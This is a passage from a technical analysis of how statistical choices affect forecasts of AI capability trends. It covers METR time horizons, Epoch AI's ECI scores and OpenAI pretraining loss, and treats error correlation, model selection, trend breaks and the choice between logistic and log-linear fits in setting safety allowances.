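Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their measures. The new estimates differed most from METR's for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincided. The two versions of GPT-4 that supplied most of the scatter in the six-model example are in the 2-to-15-minute range, so part of that scatter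 may come from how difficulty was converted into minutes.

A developer could avoid the conversion by forecasting the underlying ability score instead. Nguyen and Fithian found that their ability scores, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). They interpret this to mean that METR's method may be measuring ability well and human-equivalent time less well.

### Carrying the human times through

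In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (LessWrong, November 2026), ErnestScribbler tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the whole trend. The analysis allowed for tasks with few successful attempts, tasks that nobody completed, and failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the confidence intervals for single horizons widened by 14%.

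A widening of 14% is small because independent errors in 228 task lengths largely cancel, but errors in the same direction on every task would not. If METR's professionals were all faster or all slower than the people one wants to compare AI with, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting the failed attempts as evidence that tasks are longer than recorded raises horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas most of the corrections in METR's March note lower them.

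The human times also depend on how METR averages them and whom it hires. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) calculated that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the times by about 25%. It also acknowledged that leading engineers would be faster than the professionals it hired.

### Errors that move the line and errors that scatter the points

These results make sense once the error in a measured horizon is divided into two parts. On the log scale, with i standing for one model,

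yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + uᵢ + c + eᵢ

Here β is again the slope of the trend, uᵢ is the model's true distance from it, c is an error common to all models, and eᵢ is an error particular to that model. If METR's tasks are easy for AI, or its human times are too long, every horizon is too high by the same number of doublings. The fitted line moves up by c, but the slope and the residuals don't change. A common error therefore can't be detected from the residuals, and a prediction interval calculated from them leaves it out.

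Much of the error in METR's estimates is shared across models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the later version of METR's time-horizon paper, describes the errors as "highly correlated between models", because a sample with easy tasks raises every model's estimate. Models also tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon.

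Positively correlated errors make comparisons between models more precise than the separate intervals suggest. If two horizons each have a standard error of 0.5 doublings and their errors are independent, a 95% interval for the ratio of the horizons extends a factor of 2.6 either way. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the interval extends a factor of 1.7.

Some errors are shared only within a group of models. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), Cozmin Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute compared the success rates that METR's curve predicts with those that models achieved, and found that the gaps were correlated within blocks of models. These blocks disappeared when Ududec replaced the curve with one that treats a long task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Similar blocks of tasks remained, and Ududec could not explain them. The correlation between models matters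 for a trend line because the standard formulas assume independent errors. Five models with correlated errors provide less information than five with independent errors, and if the next release resembles them, it will probably miss the line in the same direction.

An error can also affect all models by different amounts, which changes the slope of the trend line. For example, when METR moved to its larger suite in January 2026, the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Mistakes about long tasks would have a similar effect, since only strong models solve those tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests, for instance, that METR may have assigned its more skilled professionals to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. This could not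 be tested with the available data.

### What one pooled s gets wrong

Scatter of unequal size is called heteroscedastic. Ordinary least squares still gives a reasonable slope when scatter is unequal, because errors that average out to zero at each date don't consistently push the line up or down. Kwa and colleagues got much the same trend whether or not they weighted the models by precision. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning, reports visibly unequal errors in its estimates of human solving times. Allowing for two different error sizes changed the doubling time only from 373 days to 368.

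The prediction interval is much less robust to unequal scatter than the slope is. The pooled s is a kind of average over all the models in the fit, but the next model will not be measured with average precision. If its horizon is near the top of the suite, its score will scatter more than s implies.

One remedy for unequal scatter is weighted least squares, which multiplies each squared residual by a weight, usually one over the variance of that point, so that precise measurements count for more. If the weights came only from the published standard errors, o3 would get 2.4 times the weight of the second GPT-4. Weighting improves the line, but it does not estimate how far the next model will fall from it, and it treats every departure from the line as measurement error. It also gives little weight to the newest and least precise points, which are closest to the forecast.

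A second approach lets the variance depend on capability, for instance by using one value of s below eight hours and a larger one above. This would suit a long record, but with only a handful of models, one or two of them near the top, there is too little data to estimate the second value.

The most useful remedy when setting a safety allowance is to separate true scatter from measurement error, because METR already publishes an estimate of the measurement error. The variance of each point around the line is then τ² + vᵢ, where τ is the standard deviation of the true scatter and vᵢ is the square of that model's standard error.

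### The separation worked through

We again use the six models from GPT-4 0314 to Claude Opus 4.5, and for now we treat their published errors as independent. For o3, the interval from 74 to 201 minutes is 1.44 doublings wide, which gives a standard error of 0.37 and a vᵢ of 0.14. For Claude Opus 4.5, vᵢ is 0.29.

The next step is to find τ. If the variances are right, the squared residuals, each divided by its own τ² + vᵢ, should add up to about 4, the number of models minus two. Raising τ² lowers this sum, which reaches 4 when τ² is about 0.15. The true scatter is therefore about 0.38 doublings, a factor of 1.3, compared with the pooled s of 0.66. The weighted line is almost the same as before, with a slope of 2.66 doublings a year instead of 2.67 and a fitted value for 5 February 2026 of 451 minutes instead of 447.

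For a model released on that date, uncertainty in the fitted line contributes 0.17 to the forecast variance, and the true scatter around the line contributes 0.15. If the forecast is for a measured score, test error adds to the variance by an amount that depends on where the model's score falls in the suite's range. The bounds below use a multiplier of 2.13, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is only approximate for a statistical model of this kind.

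| What the bound covers | Variance from the test | Total variance | 95% upper prediction bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 0 | 0.32 | 17 hours |
| Measured score, as precise as for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 24 hours |
| Measured score, as precise as for Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 39 hours |

Ordinary least squares also gave an upper bound of 24 hours. That bound is right for a score measured about as precisely as the earlier ones, but too high for true capability. It is too low for a score measured as imprecisely as that of Claude Opus 4.6, which would have about a 10% chance of exceeding it instead of 5%. The 39-hour bound is also too low for such a score, because it treats a lopsided error as symmetrical. Using a standard error taken only from the upper side of the interval raises the bound to about 58 hours.

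The 17-hour figure depends on assuming that errors are independent, which is doubtful because METR's errors are strongly correlated. An error shared across models widens the published intervals without adding to the scatter around the line. Subtracting all of this error from the residuals removes too much and makes τ too small.

When METR moved its tests to a new evaluation system in January 2026, it ran five models on the same older set of tasks in both systems. This gives a rough idea of the individual part of the error. The two estimates for each model differed by 5% to 53%. Treated as repeat measurements, they imply an error of about 0.26 doublings in a single result, roughly half the published standard errors. If this were the only individual error, τ would be 0.61 and the bound on true capability would be 23 hours.

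The real figure probably lies between 17 and 23 hours, because the rerun used the same tasks and so doesn't account for a model's luck in which tasks METR chose. Claude Opus 4.6's strong results on a few optimization tasks are an example of this luck. METR runs its bootstrap separately for each model, so readers can't tell from the intervals how much of the error is shared across models. Drawing the same task families for all models in each bootstrap round would show how much their estimates move together.

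Six models are too few to estimate the true scatter, τ, precisely. If errors are treated as independent, a 95% interval for τ runs from zero to about 1.8 doublings. The data are therefore compatible with all the models lying exactly on the trend, with test noise causing the apparent scatter, but also with true scatter of more than a factor of three.

A fuller version of this approach, used by Moss (2026) in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates the ability of each model, the difficulty of each task and the trend over time in a single Bayesian model. METR instead estimates a horizon for each model and then fits a line through the horizons, and the formulas in the second step do not account for uncertainty from the first. With a straight trend, Moss's model gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's.

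Moss's horizons at 80% success, however, were about a tenth of METR's, mainly because of how the model handles tasks of equal length but unequal difficulty. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar Bayesian model had produced 80% horizons about twice METR's. The choice of statistical model is therefore likely to matter far more to a developer that states its threshold at 80% success than to one that states it at 50%. Moss also warned that the intervals were too narrow because the model treated human completion times as known.

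### True capability or measured score

The natural target for a growth allowance is true capability, because what a model can do determines how dangerous it is. The interval for a measured score is wider because the test is imprecise. In the worked example, a developer that planned for the measured score near the top of the suite would allow for up to 39 hours instead of 17, though the expected model is the same in both cases. A test with more long tasks would lower the 39-hour figure without any change in the models.

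Forecasting the measured score is still useful for two reasons. First, if a policy requires stronger safeguards whenever a measured horizon passes a limit, the developer needs to know how likely the measurement is to pass it. Second, forecasters can check their forecasts only against measured scores. Even a correct interval for true capability will miss measured scores more often than its stated miss rate, so a forecaster who wants to test coverage has to include measurement error in the interval.

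The narrower bound is also easier to set too low, which is the dangerous direction. It requires subtracting measurement error from the observed scatter, and a developer that overestimates the error ends up with too small an allowance. With so few models, using the total observed scatter is a reasonable precaution, and here it raises the bound relatively little, from somewhere between 17 and 23 hours to 24.

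A bound on true capability must also account for the common error, which can be larger than all the error visible in the residuals. This error cancels out if the developer defines the threshold as a multiple of an existing model's score on the same tasks, because an error that shifts all horizons equally also shifts the threshold. It does not cancel if the threshold is a number of hours of real human work. In that case, a shift by a factor of 2.3, the size ErnestScribbler considered, would turn a bound of 17 hours into one of 40.

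## The short record of frontier releases

The trend in time horizons is based on very few models. METR used its first task suite to estimate time horizons for 33 models, 17 of which were frontier models when released. For version 1.1, it re-estimated time horizons for 14 models, including 11 frontier models. It left out some older models because they were no longer available or would have needed different software, and others because they were far behind the frontier when released.

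The ECI record is about as short. Epoch AI fits one line to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and another to the models that came before them. The reasoning line starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and had 13 points by September 2026. The earlier models' line runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and has ten points.

### How the starting date changes the slope

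METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on which models the fit includes and which tasks they attempted. The table gives each estimate in days, with METR's 95% intervals where it published them.

| Models in the fit | First suite (170 tasks) | Version 1.1 (228 tasks) | Growth in six months, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 [162, 223] | 196 | 1.9 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 [129, 211] | 131 [107, 161] | 2.6 times |
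| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 4.2 times |

Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 more than doubles the growth expected over six months. The estimate since 2024 also lies well outside the interval for the period since 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months across two task suites. This is about 110 days, which falls between the estimates for the two later windows of version 1.1.

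The choice of tasks matters partly because AI improves faster at some tasks than at others. According to Newsroom America, the November update added more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A trend fitted to tasks that a computer can score may therefore be a poor guide to progress on work that requires judgment.

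ECI scores rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among the models that came before them. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It also found a smaller acceleration in October 2024 in METR's data.

### What the quoted intervals cover

METR computes its intervals for the doubling time with the same resampling it uses for single models. Every round uses the same set of models, so the intervals don't reflect how the slope might change with a different set. The six-model example, which did account for the scatter among models, gave a 95% interval of roughly 107 to 192 days, though part of the extra width comes from using so few models.

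METR cautions that the change in doubling time between its two task suites is more surprising than the old interval would imply. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

Epoch AI's interval for the ECI growth rate is the middle 90% of the slopes from 500 resampled versions of the index. This method also keeps the same models throughout. To forecast the score of the next model on the frontier, Epoch AI takes the line from each version, adds scatter from a Student's t distribution, and averages the 500 resulting forecasts. For 10 December 2026, six months after the last model in the fit, the line is at 169.1 and the 90% prediction interval runs from 165.5 to 175.4. The standard formula, applied to the published scores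 as if they were exact, gives an upper end of 171.7, so including the uncertainty in the scores raises it by 3.7 points.

Both versions treat the 13 models as a fair and independent sample of frontier models.

### Keeping only the record-setters

METR and Epoch AI usually fit their trends to models that scored higher than every earlier one. This suits a developer worried about the most capable model, but it selects for luck as well as ability. If five equally capable models have independent test errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be 1.2 points too high. A constant excess raises the trend line without changing its slope. But if developers release models more often, each record is the highest of more scores, so the excess grows and progress looks faster than it is.

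A very small difference in score can decide whether a model enters the fit. GPT-5 Pro set a record in October 2025 with an ECI of 150.29, against 150.00 for GPT-5, although the 90% interval for its score is 3.6 points wide. It lies 2.2 points below the line, further than any other reasoning model, and accounts for almost a third of the sum of squared residuals. If it had scored 0.3 points lower, it would have dropped out of the fit, and the estimated scatter would have fallen from 1.16 points to 0.98.

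A trend line fitted only to record scores also doesn't reflect a slow period until the next record is set. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch AI's data of 1 September had beaten it. Claude Opus 5 came closest, at 161.6. The line had risen to 165.2 by 1 September, but the twelve weeks without a new record had no effect on its slope.

A new record must also exceed the old one, but the usual prediction interval is calculated without this constraint. On 2 July 2026, Epoch AI's interval ran from 159.7 to 168.0, and a good part of it was below the existing record. If 40% of the forecast distribution is below the record and 5% is above the interval's upper edge, a model that sets a new record has about an 8% chance (5 divided by 60) of scoring above that edge, rather than 5%.

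In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI tried three alternatives to this selection. One used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another carried the best score forward day by day, so that periods without a record counted as periods without progress. The third drew a straight line between records. The main conclusions held under all three. METR's selection is harder to undo, because METR prioritizes models whose evaluations inform judgments about autonomy risks and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

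### Ten models from one developer

OpenAI made ten of the 13 models in the reasoning fit, Google DeepMind made two and Anthropic made one. Successive models from one developer share staff, data and training methods, and some are variants of each other, such as o3 and o3-pro. If the residuals of ten models have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they provide as much information about the average level as 2.7 independent models (10/(1 + 9 × 0.3)).

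This is hard to detect from the residuals. The correlation between each model's residual and the next one's is 0.03, but with 13 points a true correlation of 0.4 could easily go unnoticed. An advantage common to all of OpenAI's models would not appear in the residuals, because those models mostly determine where the line is.

A line through OpenAI's ten models alone rises by 14.1 points a year, almost the same as the full fit. The frontier trend is in effect OpenAI's trend, and it could mislead another developer that applied it to its own models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic beat its own best ECI score eight times. A line through those nine models rises by 15.5 points a year, with a scatter of 1.9 points, compared with 1.2 for the frontier as a whole. Claude Fable 5 beat the overall record by less than a point, but it scored almost five points more than Claude Opus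 4.8, which Anthropic had released twelve days earlier. An allowance for Anthropic's next model has to cover steps of that size, which don't show up in full in the combined record when a competitor is already ahead.

### Early points with strong leverage

A point far from the average date pulls harder on the slope than one near the middle. Statisticians measure this with leverage,

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/Sxx

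which is how far the line moves at a model's own date when that model's score rises by one point. For a straight line the leverages always add up to 2, so the average among ten models is 0.2.

GPT-4 has a leverage of 0.68 in the fit to non-reasoning models. It came out in March 2023, almost a year before the next record-setter, Claude 3 Opus, which scored only 0.3 points more. Without GPT-4, the slope rises from 6.4 points a year to 10.8, and the scatter drops from 2.0 points to 0.5. Removing any other single model leaves the slope between 5.8 and 6.4.

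The contrast between 14 points a year and 6 thus depends heavily on one model. If the other nine give the better estimate, reasoning models have improved about 1.3 times as fast as their predecessors, rather than 2.2 times. The slow start is probably real, since Epoch AI's April 2026 report also included GPT-3.5 and still found an acceleration. But the faster slope among the nine later models is consistent with the older estimate that the pace changed in April 2024, which would make "reasoning" an imperfect label for the change.

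Early models also stabilize METR's long-run trend. Version 1.1 reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. When METR changed suites, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, while the doubling time since 2019 changed by less than a day. Because these three models, the newest of them from 2022, keep the long-run trend steady, its stability is weak evidence about the pace in 2026.

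### Models that outsiders cannot see

Public charts also omit models that developers use internally before release, or never release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers a rare look at some of them. From August to October 2026, METR staff had access to internal data on Anthropic's research and development, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They measured progress on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models in the data, all of which finished training between July and October.

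METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. That explanation is hard to defend once the internal models are included. The public trend available to outside forecasters lags behind the models that already exist and may also have the wrong slope.

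If growth is 1.9 times as fast, a developer that used to expect five points between assessments should now expect 9.5. METR's interval puts the increase between 7.5 and 14, before accounting for how far the next model might fall from the trend. METR's own judgment allowed a wider range than the statistics, and it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, includes the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. In that case, part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal. The index also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, which could exaggerate the speed-up, but signs that some growth rates had recently risen again point the other way.

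### Breaks in the trend

After a change of pace, a forecaster has few new models to fit. Including older models may give the wrong slope, but excluding them leaves the slope very uncertain. The four fits to ECI scores below illustrate both choices. Each forecasts the score of a model released on 10 December 2026, using the standard formula and treating the existing scores as exact.

| Frontier models in the fit | Points a year | Scatter | Forecast | 95% upper prediction bound |
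|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, since GPT-4 | 13.6 | 3.2 | 167.9 | 174.3 |
| 13, since o1-mini | 14.2 | 1.2 | 169.1 | 171.7 |
| 8, since GPT-5 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 171.2 | 174.2 |
| 5, since GPT-5.2 Pro | 16.7 | 0.9 | 171.3 | 176.0 |

The 18-model fit has the most data, but its bound is the furthest above its own line, by 6.4 points, because one straight line does not fit all 18 models well and the formula counts the misfit as scatter. The five-model fit has the least scatter, but its bound is still 4.6 points above its line because five points determine a slope poorly and leave only three degrees of freedom. The 13-model fit gives the lowest bound, which is reassuring only if the trend changed with o1-mini and has not changed since. The steeper slopes in the last two rows raise some doubt about whether it has stayed the same since then.

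Epoch AI has evidence for the first. It tested how well different curves, including some that bend upward continuously, predicted later data. Across the three measures that showed an acceleration, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. A fourth measure, based on machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

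Searching for a break also makes it easier to find one. A commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that a piecewise line can always beat a simple one by using its extra parameter to fit the last point exactly. A forecaster who picks the break date after looking at the data should therefore test the fit on models released later. Early evidence of a break can also be thin. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an early report of faster growth in METR's data rested on six models. Later measurements supported the report, though nobody could have known at the time that they would.

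The most recent possible break in trend is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses that OpenAI had published for 13 models, measured on OpenAI's own code. They fitted two lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

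The ratio of seven is fragile because its denominator is small. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop of 0.08 is about as large as the whole decline of the first line up to February 2026. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Starting the fit at GPT-4 would probably make the first line almost flat and the ratio far higher. The losses of the two earliest models may also not be comparable with the rest, since OpenAI later changed how it divides text into the units that a model predicts.

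The cause of the break matters more to a forecast than the exact ratio. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch comes from a backlog of research, and the loss should soon fall more slowly. OpenAI's explanation is partly compatible with this. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company mainly credits long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly credits automation. Unlike a backlog, automation could keep the pace high or raise it. A straight line through 2026 can't show which explanation is right.

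A break in loss does not necessarily mean a break in capability, either. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect that later stage. Capability growth, as measured by ECI, sped up in 2024 while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, and the loss began to fall steeply two years later.

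Breaks in a trend can also reverse. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer cheaply multiply the computation they use for reinforcement learning. After a year, a 3.5-month doubling time gives a horizon more than three times as long as a seven-month one. A forecaster who thinks both are plausible needs an interval that covers both, and neither fit provides that on its own.

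### Remedies and their limits

The simplest check is to refit the line with each model left out in turn. For the 13 reasoning models, the slope stays between 13.8 and 14.6 points a year, so no single release determines it. The same check shows GPT-4's influence on the earlier line. It works less well when two influential models are very similar, like the two GPT-4 versions in METR's data, because removing one leaves the other in place. It also can't show how a new kind of model would have scored.

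Resampling whole developers instead of single models would account for the dependence between releases from the same company, but the frontier record has too few developers for this to work well. With three to draw from, 30% of the samples would contain no OpenAI model and at most three distinct models. Some would contain only Claude Fable 5, and a line of any slope can pass through a single point. It is more practical to fit each developer separately, as with Anthropic's nine models, or to use a hierarchical model, which gives each developer its own level but assumes the levels are similar.

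Bayesian priors add outside information about the slope and the scatter. Suppose a forecaster trusts only the five newest models, whose slope is 16.7 points a year with a standard error of 2.3. The eight reasoning models before them had a slope of 12.6. If the forecaster uses 12.6 as the prior mean, with a standard deviation of 3 to allow for a change of pace, the combined slope is 15.2 with a standard deviation of 1.8. Someone who doubted that the pace had changed might use a standard deviation of 1.1, the standard error of the earlier slope, and would get 13.4. With so few data, the answer largely reflects the forecaster's prior opinion about whether the trend changed, but the prior makes that opinion explicit, so others can dispute it.

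A prior on scatter is easier to defend, because the scatter may stay similar even when the slope changes. Pooling the residuals from the two separate lines raises the degrees of freedom from three to nine and cuts the one-sided 95% multiplier from 2.35 to 1.83. But the pooled scatter is larger (1.07 points instead of 0.87), so the upper bound falls only from 176.0 to 175.8.

A forecaster can also publish results for several windows, chosen before seeing the slopes, to show readers how much the choice matters. In the ECI table, the upper bounds range from 171.7 to 176.0, a difference equal to almost four months of growth. A cautious developer could adopt the highest bound, although that favors the window with the fewest data points. The four windows are also far from independent because they all contain the same five latest models, so their results would agree even if those five were unusual.

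## Choosing between log-linear and logistic fits

METR and Epoch AI both forecast with straight lines, METR on a logarithmic scale of task length and Epoch AI on the ECI scale. A straight line has no upper limit, but many things that grow quickly at first slow down later. A forecaster who expects a slowdown can instead fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. The standard prediction interval is calculated as if the chosen curve shape were correct, so it excludes uncertainty about which shape to use.

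### The two equations

A log-linear fit to a measure y at date x has the equation

log y = a + bx

It assumes that y grows by the same percentage in every period, however large it already is. A logistic fit has the equation

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the steepness, and x₀ is the midpoint, the date when y reaches half of L. The percentage growth rate is k(1 − y/L), which falls as y approaches L. While y is much smaller than L, the rate is almost k and the curve looks exponential. The equation also assumes that the curve is symmetric about its midpoint, which early data cannot confirm.

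METR also fits a logistic curve to each model's results, but that curve relates success to task length and doesn't show what shape the trend across models takes.

### Scores with a known ceiling

Suppose four models, released at equal intervals, score 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% on a benchmark. A straight line fitted to these scores rises by about 21 points per release. It forecasts 92% for the fifth model and 113% for the sixth, which is impossible. An exponential curve forecasts about 150% for the fifth. Any rising line or exponential eventually passes 100%, so neither can describe a capped score for long.

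The logit transform solves this by replacing the score p, written as a fraction, with the logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If p follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals k(x − x₀), which is a straight line in x. In the example, the four scores become roughly −2, −1, 0 and 1. The line continues to 2 and 3, which convert back to 88% and 95%. A forecaster can therefore use the ordinary regression formulas on the logit scale and convert the ends of the prediction interval back into percentages.

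The interval is asymmetric once converted to percentages. If it extends 1.5 logit units either side of the 88% forecast for the fifth model, it runs from 62% to 97%, or 26 points below the forecast and 9 above. The 9-point rise would still cut the failure rate from 12% to 3%. Near the ceiling, stating a growth allowance in odds rather than percentage points makes such large changes in reliability visible.

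Errors in the answer key can put the real ceiling below 100%. With a ceiling of 95%, the logit transform becomes ln(p/(0.95 − p)). The transformed value of a 50% score rises only from 0 to 0.1, but that of a 94% score rises from 2.8 to 4.5. A wrong ceiling therefore causes the largest errors in the transformed scores of the newest and strongest models, which have the greatest influence on the forecast.

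S-curves can forecast well when the data are smooth and plentiful. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracked how AI agents' scores rose during 12-hour runs, averaged over 134 tasks. An S-curve in the logarithm of elapsed time fitted much better than a log-linear curve. Fits to the early part of the runs predicted the rest well for five models, but less well for GPT-5.4, which was less available in the second half of the experiment. The fit improved as the researchers averaged over more tasks. A trend across frontier models can't be smoothed this way, because each release supplies a single noisy point.

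### Ceilings that early data cannot reveal

A time horizon has no known maximum, so a forecaster who wants a logistic fit has to estimate the ceiling from the data. The logistic equation can be rewritten to show why this is so hard:

y = E / (1 + E/L)

The early part of a logistic curve closely matches an exponential. When the exponential reaches 5% of the logistic's ceiling, the logistic is only about 5% below it. Individual AI models scatter around the trend by much more than that.

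A logistic curve with a ceiling of 50 hours fits the six METR models from the worked example, GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, with a scatter of 0.67 doublings. With a ceiling of 500 hours the scatter is 0.66, the same as for the log-linear fit, which has no ceiling. The three fits are almost equally good because the best of the six models had reached only 11% of the lower ceiling. But for November 2028, three years after the last of these models, the curve with the lower ceiling gives 48 hours and the one with the higher ceiling gives 365.

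Kwa and colleagues considered but rejected a logistic trend for their original data. They wrote that, because the trend showed no sign of levelling off, it was "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". METR adds that when only the left side of a logistic curve is visible, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. An exponential already explained at least 96% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, and with only 12 frontier models, Kwa and colleagues expected curves with more parameters to overfit. Linear growth in hours and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fitted poorly.

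### Four curves through METR's data

Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compared four trends on METR's version 1.1 data. In its Bayesian model, average task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so a linear trend in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic trend lets that growth accelerate, and a power-law trend lets it speed up or slow down. The saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

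All four trends fit about equally well. Moss scored them by leave-one-out prediction, which measures how well a statistical model predicts each observation from the others, and the scores differed by at most about six points. The table gives the average date at which each trend reaches a threshold, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column is for 80% success on a randomly chosen task of that length.

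| Trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) | October 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) | January 2029 |
| Power-law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) | June 2029 |
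| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear trend's 95% interval for reaching a one-month horizon begins in March 2028. The quadratic trend, which fits the past equally well, reaches that horizon in November 2027 on average, four months earlier. An interval computed from one curve covers only uncertainty about that curve's parameters, not the possibility that another curve is right. Under the saturating trend, models almost never reach a one-month horizon, so the difference between it and the other trends can't be measured in months.

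If early data cannot locate a ceiling, the ceiling in a saturating Bayesian fit probably comes largely from the prior, the assumptions the analyst supplies before seeing the data. Similarly, Moss found that for a trend that reaches infinity at a finite date, the data hardly moved the estimated date from where the prior had put it. The power-law trend was free to bend downward but bent upward.

A METR staff member replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that the other curves seemed unlikely to fit the earlier trend well. The staff member guessed that the linear trend and a power law that bends slightly upward would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data. Their scores still differed by only about three points, but adding the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss saw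 little reason to go back that far, and the kink supports this view because a forecast for the next model depends mostly on the trend after the kink.

Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, followed up by fitting a line with one bend. The line bent in early 2024 and was more than seven times as steep afterwards. Stacking, which weights curves by how well their combination predicts held-out data, gave the bent line 64% of the weight and the straight line the rest. Korenblit called this only a lean towards the bent line, because the two fitted almost equally well.

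### Equal steps on the chart and equal steps in ability

A straight line on a logarithmic axis suggests steady progress only if each doubling of the time horizon represents the same advance. In their October 2026 analysis, Nguyen and Fithian found that the advance varies. They fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to task difficulty, and it is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

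If ability rose steadily, the time horizon would rise quickly through the flat stretch and then more slowly. Most frontier models from March 2023 to October 2024 had horizons in that stretch, and the supposed change of pace in early 2024 falls in the same period, so some of that change could come from the tasks. The same could happen above 30 hours, where METR's suite ended. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the near-linear relation, and they warn that checks on a linear model would not reveal a departure from it. They don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons, and their method doesn't use release dates.

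Other capability measures have the same problem as time horizons. Judging whether capability is growing steadily, accelerating or levelling off requires an interval scale, on which equal differences always represent equal amounts of the thing measured, as centimetres do for length. Nobody has shown that any capability measure is an interval scale. Gaining the last ten points on a benchmark may require a much larger increase in ability than gaining the first ten, or a much smaller one. The spacing of ECI scores depends on an assumed S-shaped relation between ability and benchmark scores, and a different assumption would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others.

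The same trend can be exponential in one unit, linear in another, and level off in a third. After its March 2026 correction, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 719. Measured in minutes, this increase is larger than all earlier progress combined. Measured in doublings, it is only about a fifth of the advance from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Both scales rank the models in the same order, so the test results cannot determine which scale gives the true size of the increase.

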